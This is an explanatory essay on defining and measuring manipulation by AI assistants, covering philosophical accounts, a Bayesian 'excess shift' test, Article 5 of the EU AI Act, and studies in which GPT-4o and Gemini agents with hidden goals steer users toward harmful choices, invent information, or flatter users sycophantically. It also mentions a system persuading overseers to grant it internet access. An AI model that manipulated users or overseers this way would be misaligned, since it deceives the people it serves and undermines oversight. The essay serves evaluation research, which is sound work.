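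In Renzo's account, the manipulator uses the victim's ability to reason. The man who saw only the second slot machine's records, for instance, reasoned sensibly about what the owner showed him. This account fits AI systems well, since they mostly influence people by giving them things to reason about.

Renzo also counts doing the right thing for the wrong reason as falling short. This covers a case that the distance and action versions of the Bayesian test miss. The man with the old boiler was right to want a heat pump, but he wanted one because of the length and tone of the assistant's answer. Under Renzo's account, the assistant manipulated him if it padded its answer to persuade him, even though an ideal listener would also have bought the heat pump.

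The main objection to these accounts is that "reasons" can mean several things. The patient whose doctor hid a worrying study had good reason to accept the treatment, given what she knew, but if the treatment was in fact wrong for her, she also had good reason to refuse it. A verifier must decide which kind of reason matters before judging whether the doctor stopped her from responding to her reasons. The Bayesian definition has the same problem, because the verifier must decide what the ideal listener knows about the doctor.

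All three accounts also require the manipulator to act intentionally. To apply them to an AI system, a developer would need a behavioural test of intent like the one Ward and colleagues tried on GPT-4.

### Trickery

Iago hints that Desdemona is unfaithful and gets Othello to read too much into a misplaced handkerchief. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) uses cases like this to argue that manipulators operate three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulating people means trying to move them further from these ideals.

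The idea of bypassed reason covers more than the Bayesian definition does. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. This is true, and she already knows it. He says it only to make her anxious, so that he can bully her into visiting his family. Jill's beliefs may be what they should be, in which case they have not shifted more than Bayesian updating warrants.

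But the Bayesian definition is clearer about relevance. Noggle concedes that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. Bayes' rule supplies one for beliefs, because a fact is relevant to a claim if its likelihood ratio isn't 1. An ideal listener who knew that Iago had planted the handkerchief would give it a ratio of about 1 and ignore it.

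Other trickery accounts add conditions. Anne Barnhill requires that the influence typically or probably goes against the person's interests. A picture that makes a smoker overestimate the risk and quit might therefore be manipulation for Noggle but not for Barnhill. Claudia Mills says that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, and know that the reasons are bad. On her account, the teacher who honestly offered the earlier primes as evidence about 2,047 was not manipulating. Her condition is harder to apply to a language model that has learned to use bad arguments, because a verifier would have to find out whether the model knows they are bad.

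These philosophers also disagree about whose standards matter. Suppose a sincere believer in astrology persuades a friend to sell her house because of a horoscope. The horoscope is a good reason to sell by the believer's standards but a bad one by objective standards. The Bayesian definition uses the friend's prior and the correct likelihoods, so under its action version the believer manipulated her if she sold because she gave the horoscope too much weight.

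### Pressure

Pressure accounts of manipulation start from cases like emotional blackmail and nagging, which don't have to involve a trick. Joel Feinberg ordered ways of getting people to act from most to least forceful, starting with outright compulsion and ending with simple requests. Manipulation comes somewhere near the gentler end. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist.

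Suppose a teenager wants a £400 phone that his mother thinks is worth only £150 to the family. Buying it would leave her £250 worse off, so she refuses. He then asks for it every evening. She would pay £10 to avoid each argument and correctly expects about 30 more. Avoiding them all is therefore worth about £300 to her, which is more than the £250 she would lose on the phone, so she buys it.

The teenager nagged her into buying the phone, but her beliefs are accurate, so the excess shift is zero. An ideal listener with her preferences would also have bought it, and the teenager would have nagged that listener in the same way. None of the three versions of the test therefore counts the nagging as manipulation. The same is true of emotional blackmail, as when the doctor made it clear that he would be upset if his patient refused a drug.

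One reply is that people who give in to pressure are usually making a mistake. Noggle explained sulking this way in 1996. In his example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted, but his sulking makes his wishes seem more important than they should on her turn.

In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure in general, arguing that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Suppose the mother expects only 10 more evenings of nagging. Holding out would cost her £100, so she knows that buying the phone is the worse option, but she buys it anyway to get some peace tonight. A developer could make the Bayesian definition cover this case by requiring the ideal listener to act on its own judgement as well as update correctly. The revised definition would still miss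 the mother who expected 30 evenings, and so would Noggle's account, since she made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing.

The Bayesian definition does cover pressure that relies on exaggeration. Suppose a woman wants to cancel a fitness app and will stay only if she thinks it more than 50% likely that her running group would disapprove of her cancelling. Her estimate is 20%. The app's assistant tells everyone who tries to cancel that their group will be disappointed in them, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her estimate unchanged. If she moves to 60% and stays, the excess shift is 40 points. But if she already knew that the group would disapprove, the message would cause no excess shift, and the definition would not count it as manipulation.

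Real appeals often mix evidence with emotional pressure. In one of Sunstein's puzzle cases, a father who lives in a remote part of California asks his adult child to visit. He says that raising a child wasn't always a lot of fun, and that he may not live much longer. The remark about his health may be evidence the child had been overlooking. The definition provides a way to assess whether the child gives that evidence the right weight, but not a way to assess the guilt.

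It seems best to give pressure a separate rule. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition already combined trickery with pressure aimed at a person's weaknesses. Philosophers complain that joining the two with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common, but a developer doesn't need them to have anything in common. The rule for pressure could forbid an assistant to penalize users for refusing, or to threaten to. It would have to allow an assistant to tell users about bad consequences it didn't create, such as the danger of driving with bad brakes. It would also have to deal with ordinary bargaining, because a discount that expires at midnight penalizes refusal too.

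### The accounts applied to six cases

The accounts are easier to compare if the details of each case are fixed:

1. **Subliminal advertising:** a flashed message makes people buy a drink without their noticing it.
2. **Emotional blackmail:** a man openly says that he will stop visiting his sister unless she lends him money, and he means it.
3. **Selective truth:** a seller shows a trusting buyer the favourable test results and hides the others.
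4. **Graphic warning:** a picture reminds a smoker of a risk she already knows about, and she doesn't end up overestimating it.
5. **Survival frame:** a clinic's assistant is trained to get patients to agree to operations. It always says "90% survive", and patients take this as a recommendation.
6. **Valid proof:** a tutor gives a student a proof, and she checks every step.

| Account | Subliminal advertising | Emotional blackmail | Selective truth | Graphic warning | Survival frame | Valid proof |
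|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Non-rational influence | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damage to reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bayesian definition | Depends | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

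"Yes" means the case counts as manipulation. Some entries are debatable. For example, the survival frame counts as trickery or as damage to reasoning only if the assistant's training gives it something like an intention to mislead.

The Bayesian row assumes an ideal listener who knows how the sender selects messages and who can learn logic. Other assumptions would change the entries for selective truth, the survival frame and the valid proof.

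Subliminal advertising is the clearest case of bypassed reason, but it is the hardest case for the Bayesian definition. A flashed message is no evidence that a drink tastes good, so if it made people expect to enjoy the drink more, that would be an excess shift. If it only made them want the drink, the result would depend on whether the ideal listener has their old desires or their new ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which.

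Four of the accounts, including the Bayesian one, agree about nearly everything here. They disagree about cases like the testimonial that was openly hand-picked and the padded answer about the heat pump, which led the man to the right decision.

No account of manipulation covers both emotional blackmail and selective truth without listing alternative conditions. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have each argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures everything that people call manipulation. Barnhill makes the more practical suggestion of identifying the particular feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. The Bayesian definition is easier to defend under this approach, because it then has to identify only the cases in which a sender exploits the way people update.

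### Definitions in AI research and developers' documents

AI researchers have mostly combined the philosophical accounts. Kenton and colleagues, whose definition covers bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and pressure, also require that the person's response benefits the system by helping it meet its training objective, so a random error that gains it nothing doesn't count. They don't require intent. All six cases except the proof could count if the system benefited. They accepted this breadth because they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps the user. They were particularly worried that a system might manipulate the people whose feedback trains it, or persuade an overseer to give it access to the internet.

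Carroll and colleagues organised the subject around four questions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it is harmful. They defined a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people understand so little about how AI systems work that much of what the systems do may already count as covert. A definition that requires covertness could therefore still classify too much behavior as manipulation. Asking users whether a system tried to change their minds isn't a reliable check, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

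Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, though it also borrows Noggle's term "faulty mental state" from the trickery account. It treats coercion separately, as forcibly restricting people's choices, and its definition doesn't mention the milder pressure of nagging or sulking.

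The paper distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attack on a person's reasoning, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their detriment. Excess shift doesn't correspond to either. An assistant that tries to fool someone and fails causes process harm without an excess shift. A smoker who quits out of exaggerated fear has an excess shift but may be better off.

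*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in model cards or published rules for their models' behaviour. Anyone judging such a rule needs to know which account of manipulation it follows. A rule against hidden influence would let an assistant make open threats, while one that forbids only exploiting biases would let it hide test results from a user who reasons correctly about the results he sees.

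### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

One definition of manipulation has legal force in the EU. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, dates the bans from 2 February 2025 in its summary *Prohibited practices*. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

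In the official text from the Council of the EU, the main ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
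4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's wording draws on several of the philosophical accounts. "Subliminal" comes from the account based on literal bypassing, "deceptive" from the one based on trickery, and the impaired ability to decide from the one based on damage to reasoning. The Act's explanatory text also includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The European Commission adds that manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases and other weaknesses. Its reference to cognitive biases is the part closest to the Bayesian definition.

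The third condition also contains a "but for" test. It compares the person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique, while the Bayesian definition compares it with the one an ideal listener would have made after the same message. A train timetable also leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, but it isn't manipulation under the Act because it doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. What the Act counts as manipulation therefore depends largely on what "informed" means.

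Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed while the Act was still a draft that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes this definition circular if manipulation means impairing informed decisions. A measured excess shift could help by giving a regulator evidence of impaired judgement that doesn't depend on first classifying the message as manipulative.

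Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to protect people's preferences, because a system could change what people want long before this affects what they do, but the final ban refers only to distorted behaviour.

The European Commission says that the ban also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it to, although the word "purposefully" might suggest that intent is required. In this respect, the law is closer to the distance and action versions of the Bayesian test than to philosophical accounts that require intent. However, the Bundesnetzagentur describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding.

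A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Base-rate neglect isn't specific to any of these groups, so a system that exploits it in ordinary customers would be prohibited as manipulation only if the main ban covered it. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it didn't change the wording of either manipulation ban.

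Article 5 differs from the Bayesian definition mainly in requiring significant harm. A garage that sells a few customers an unnecessary £500 warranty by exploiting base-rate neglect has manipulated them under the Bayesian definition, but may well not have broken this law. The text from the Council of the EU includes harms that build up over time, which might matter for an assistant that repeatedly does this to the same people. Under the same text, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A developer can therefore comply with Article 5 even if its assistant regularly profits from users' mistakes.

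## Applying the definition to an AI system's messages

To find out whether an assistant exploits its users' reasoning errors, an evaluator has to track their beliefs through a conversation and work out how much those beliefs should have changed. This is easier with an AI system than with a human salesperson, because the evaluator can test the same assistant with thousands of people and vary one factor at a time. Four recent experiments covered parts of this evaluation, but none included a calculation of what an ideal Bayesian listener would have believed.

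### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man's video calls keep dropping, and his broadband company's assistant suggests a faster line. The evaluator would:

1. Ask the man how likely it is that a faster line would fix his calls, before the conversation, after each message and at the end.
2. Estimate the likelihood ratio of each message.
3. Work out what an ideal listener with the man's prior would believe after each message.
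4. Have similar customers talk to a control assistant that has the same facts but no sales target.
5. Test whether the assistant would choose different messages for a listener who updates correctly.

The man starts at 20%, and the conversation goes like this:

| Assistant's message | Likelihood ratio | Ideal listener's belief | Man's belief | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test found that his line is slow | 4 | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
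| The same test result in other words | 1 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| A neighbour's calls improved after upgrading | 1.5 | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| His calls drop even when the line is quiet | 1/3 | 33% | 70% | +37 points |

If the evaluator had asked about the man's belief only before and after the conversation, they would know only that it rose by 50 points. The full record shows that he treated a repetition as new evidence and then hardly reacted to the one message that counted against the upgrade. If the faster line is worth buying only when his belief is above 50%, he buys it and the ideal listener doesn't.

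Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that repeatedly asking people for their beliefs may encourage them to keep their answers steady. A customer who has just typed 75% may not want to type 35% a minute later, which could explain part of the gap in the last row. The evaluator can check this by questioning some customers only at the start and the end.

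Estimating likelihood ratios is harder when messages overlap. The neighbour's experience may show only that lines on the street are slow, which the test had already shown for this line. The likelihood ratio for the neighbour's experience would then be 1 instead of 1.5, the ideal listener would finish at 25%, and the excess shift would be 45 points. The ratio would also be close to 1 if the company could always find a satisfied neighbour, as with the shop's testimonials.

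Comparing the sales conversation with the control measures the effect of the sales target, but not how far either belief is from what the evidence supports. Suppose customers who hear the same facts from the control assistant finish at 55%. They are too confident by 22 points, so only 15 of the man's 37 points of overconfidence come from the way the sales assistant presented the facts. It is fair to ask the developer to remove those 15 points, but the other 22 may be beyond its control.

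For the last step, the evaluator could tell the assistant in the prompt that the customer gives no weight to repetition, changing the listener as in the test with the hand-picked testimonials. The evaluator would need to compare many conversations because the assistant's wording varies from run to run. If the assistant repeats the test result in 40% of conversations with ordinary customers and 10% with this customer, it probably repeats itself because repetition sways ordinary customers.

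In many real conversations, the evaluator can't observe the prior or the likelihoods. A customer may have had no definite belief until somebody asked for a percentage. For a claim such as "a degree is worth the money", it is hard to say how often an assistant would produce a given argument if the claim were false. The evaluator also can't identify a mistake from people's beliefs alone. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by Molavi implying that almost any set of final beliefs is compatible with Bayesian updating on a false model of the evidence, except when somebody comes to believe something they had completely ruled out.

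### Beliefs that move too much

One test uses only the beliefs that people report. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that when a Bayesian's beliefs move, the Bayesian must on average become more certain by a matching amount. They define two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new belief − old belief)² over all the changes

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

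For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence is like.

Suppose a woman's belief in a claim goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and up to 0.8 again. Each change is 0.3, so her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.27. Her uncertainty falls by 0.09, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Her movement is three times the fall in her uncertainty.

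This path proves nothing about her, because the equality holds only on average over many paths. She may have heard three independent reports, each of which had an 80% chance of being right, and updated perfectly on all of them. These are all the ways that could have turned out:

| Reports | How often this happens | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
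| The first two agree and the third differs | 16% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| The first two disagree | 32% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.165 | 0.165 |

About a third of the time, a perfect Bayesian's beliefs would therefore move as much as hers did. People who hear three reports that agree offset this, because they become much more certain while their beliefs move little.

The averages match because of the martingale property. For any single change of belief,

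movement − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

A Bayesian's new belief equals the old one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The formula also shows that movement is too large on average when people's beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, and too small when they tend to drift away from it.

A single path of beliefs is informative only if it is extreme. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. The woman's belief would have to swing between 0.5 and 0.8 at least 23 times to reach that total. There is no comparable lower limit, because a Bayesian can become nearly certain through a long series of tiny steps.

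An evaluator should therefore pool many conversations. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 20 conversations like the woman's. Even 20 may be too few to detect a small bias. They simulated people who overreact slightly to evidence, with a β of 1.2 in Grether's rule, and gave them long series of signals. The test detected the bias 10% of the time with 10 people and 62% of the time with 100. Base-rate neglect also produces too much movement, because forgetting part of the prior pulls beliefs back towards 50%. Underreacting to evidence produces too little movement.

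A change that starts from exactly 50% always scores zero on the test. A thousand people who all went from 50% to 75% would therefore pass, although no group of Bayesians with accurate priors should do that. The evaluator should also check whether beliefs rise or fall on average. The equality also assumes that people's starting beliefs are accurate overall. If customers give a set of claims a 20% chance of being true, about 20% of those claims should be true, so an evaluator can't test only false claims.

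Careless reporting also adds to the measured excess movement. If people's answers vary randomly around their real beliefs with a standard deviation of 10 points, each step adds 0.02 to the expected excess. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected for this when they studied how five language models learned from laboratory data, and found that the models still overreacted to new results. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models in place of human listeners, although choosing chemistry experiments is very different from listening to a salesman.

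### Excess movement doesn't identify a manipulator

People also change their beliefs too much when nobody is trying to persuade them. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who updated their forecasts of 291 geopolitical events over time. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of the year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among the more active forecasters. Users may well change their beliefs too much when talking with a chatbot, too.

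To attribute the excess movement to an assistant, the evaluator needs a control conversation with similar people. The evaluator also needs to know which way beliefs moved, because movement is a sum of squared changes and so counts changes away from the assistant's goal as much as changes towards it. Even if users' beliefs move more than the control group's, and towards the assistant's goal, the assistant may not have chosen its messages to produce that effect.

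Some exploitation produces too little movement. The sycophantic chatbot that could invent data agreed with whatever its user had just said, so it usually pushed her further in the direction she already leaned. A user who climbs steadily from 50% to 99% in steps with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves only 0.03 in total, while her uncertainty falls by 0.24. An evaluator who looked only for excess movement would miss this. If the truth later comes out, the roughly half of these users who were sure of a falsehood each move by about 0.98 in one step. Average movement across all the users is then at least 0.49, about twice what their initial uncertainty allows.

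An assistant could also change how much people update their beliefs without changing the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 16 should count as much as four independent hints with a ratio of 2 each, but people may update more on the hints. An assistant that learned to give out its evidence in small pieces could therefore shift people's beliefs further without saying anything false. Asking people for their beliefs after each message would help the evaluator notice this.

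### Manipulative wording and actual influence

An easier method is to count manipulative phrases in the assistant's messages. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives reasons to doubt that we can learn much about users' beliefs this way. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investment funds or food supplements. The researchers gave one version a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another the same kind of goal without telling it to use those cues, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards instead.

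The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The version instructed to manipulate used them in 30.3% of its messages, and the other version in 8.8%. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or gave away part of their bonus. Outside the policy conversations, the explicit instructions strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements.

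Results for individual cues were mixed. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the world around them. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make those appeals look less effective than they are.

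The study couldn't have separated exploitation from ordinary persuasion, because it recorded beliefs or preferences on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after but didn't estimate how much change the arguments justified. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because both kinds of influence contribute to it. The control cards also favoured one side, so the study compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. A strong effect could come from exploited biases, or simply from getting answers to questions about a fund.

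Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that giving an agent manipulative techniques added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal. Their 233 participants considered several hypothetical decisions, about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had four options, one designed to be best and the others to be harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent built on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third agent had the same incentive plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

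In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had the list, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. (These figures come from the study's results section; its abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Most people found the manipulative agents helpful.

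Because the researchers built in a best option, they could show that many people chose badly, but this doesn't show that they reasoned badly. The agent with the list made up information in about 4% of its messages about purchases, and someone who believes an invented product feature may reason well and still choose the wrong product. Whether that counts as manipulation depends, as before, on whether the ideal listener knows about the 100 points. The study can't show how much of the shift came from misplaced trust and how much from errors in weighing what the agent said.

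*The Hidden Puppet Master* studied more everyday requests. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on matters such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement before and after. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and in others none. Beliefs moved by only 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation was about 22, so a few people's beliefs must have moved a great deal.

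The existing detection frameworks barely tracked these changes. The best measure, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the changes. GPT-4o's direct predictions did better, but they missed people's final beliefs by 14 points on average, more than the 10-point limit in the snoring device example.

This study couldn't have identified exploitation either, because it compared harmful incentives with beneficial ones, and an assistant can exploit a bias for somebody's benefit or give sound evidence for a choice that turns out badly. Many of the statements were also too vague to have a correct probability. One was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. An evaluator would have to replace it with a checkable statement, such as that a given fund will be worth more in five years.

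### Following beliefs turn by turn

Moore and colleagues came closest to collecting the record an evaluator needs. They analysed 255 conversations, most of them with GPT-5 as the persuader. In the standard version, participants rated their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" before the conversation, after each of four messages, and at the end. In the control conversations, participants rated a claim but talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Beliefs moved significantly more when the conversation was about the claim.

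The paths fell into two groups. In 44 conversations people barely moved, changing by about 4 points on average. In another 40 they moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Surveying people only before and after would have missed the early movement and the partial return. People may have overreacted to the first message and then corrected themselves, or the later messages may have been weaker. The researchers can't tell which without likelihoods.

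They also had a language model score the persuader's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Among 32 participants in the standard version, more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, while logic and emotion showed no clear relationship with it. The same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. The persuader chose its style in response to each person, so these results don't show that emotional messages are harmless or that people see through appeals to authority.

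The movement test would be misleading here. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the participant started at or below 50, and against it otherwise, so successful persuasion usually moved people back towards the middle. Someone who mistook GPT-5 for an impartial adviser would show excess movement even if they applied Bayes' rule perfectly. That movement would come from their false model of the sender, which the test wouldn't distinguish from base-rate neglect. The ratings also measured agreement with rather subjective claims, which isn't quite the same as a probability.

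Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener. It represents a person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of connected claims in which a change in one changes the others. For example, a listener who comes to believe that short videos damage attention also becomes more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate points, the network adjusts its probabilities, and another step produces a reply. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving this listener 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing the same role 65.

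The researchers designed the network to change its beliefs as people do, and gave each simulated person a weakness for logic, emotion or authority, so despite its name it is not an ideal listener. If an evaluator used it as the standard, they would find almost no excess shift when an assistant exploited those weaknesses, because the network's beliefs would shift too. It could help predict what a real user will believe. The evaluator could then build a second network with the same claims but correct likelihoods and no weakness for style, and subtract one network's belief from the other's.

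Results depend heavily on the quality of the simulation. Moore and colleagues tried a persuader that only restated the claim in every message. Ordinary language models playing the listener shifted more in response to this than to GPT-5's real arguments, while the network shifted less. This casts doubt on tests that involve no people. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models talk to GPT-4o, which acted as both the user and the judge, and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. The scores had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance, which may reflect GPT-4o's behavior more than how people would have responded.

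### An experiment that could tell the difference

Researchers need a question with known likelihoods to separate exploitation from ordinary persuasion. Google DeepMind's researchers invented the supplements in their study, so they could also have invented evidence about them with known likelihoods.

Suppose a computer randomly decides whether a fictional supplement works, with a 30% chance that it does. It then generates results for ten volunteers. Each volunteer has a 60% chance of improving if the supplement works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so an improvement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a failure to improve has a ratio of 2/3. Participants know these numbers and earn money for accurate estimates. The assistant sees all ten results and is instructed to sell the supplement.

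If six volunteers improved and four didn't, an ideal listener who saw all ten results would put the chance that the supplement works at 49%. Now suppose the assistant mentions only the six who improved. An ideal listener who knows that the assistant saw ten results and reports only successes will work out that the other four failed, and stay at 49%. A listener who treats the six as randomly chosen results will reach 83%, an excess shift of 34 points.

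The researchers could tell half the participants how the assistant selects results. If those participants still reach 83%, they are failing to use what they know, and the assistant benefits from that reasoning error. If only the uninformed participants reach 83%, the problem is misplaced trust, which disclosure would fix. A third group could see all ten results in a plain list, to show how far people go wrong without an assistant.

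The researchers would then rerun the assistant, telling it that its listener knows how many volunteers there were. If it starts to mention the failures, it had probably been relying on people not to ask about them. People may take more care over percentages in a paid game than with a chatbot they have used for months, so the experiment would probably underestimate the excess shift in ordinary use.
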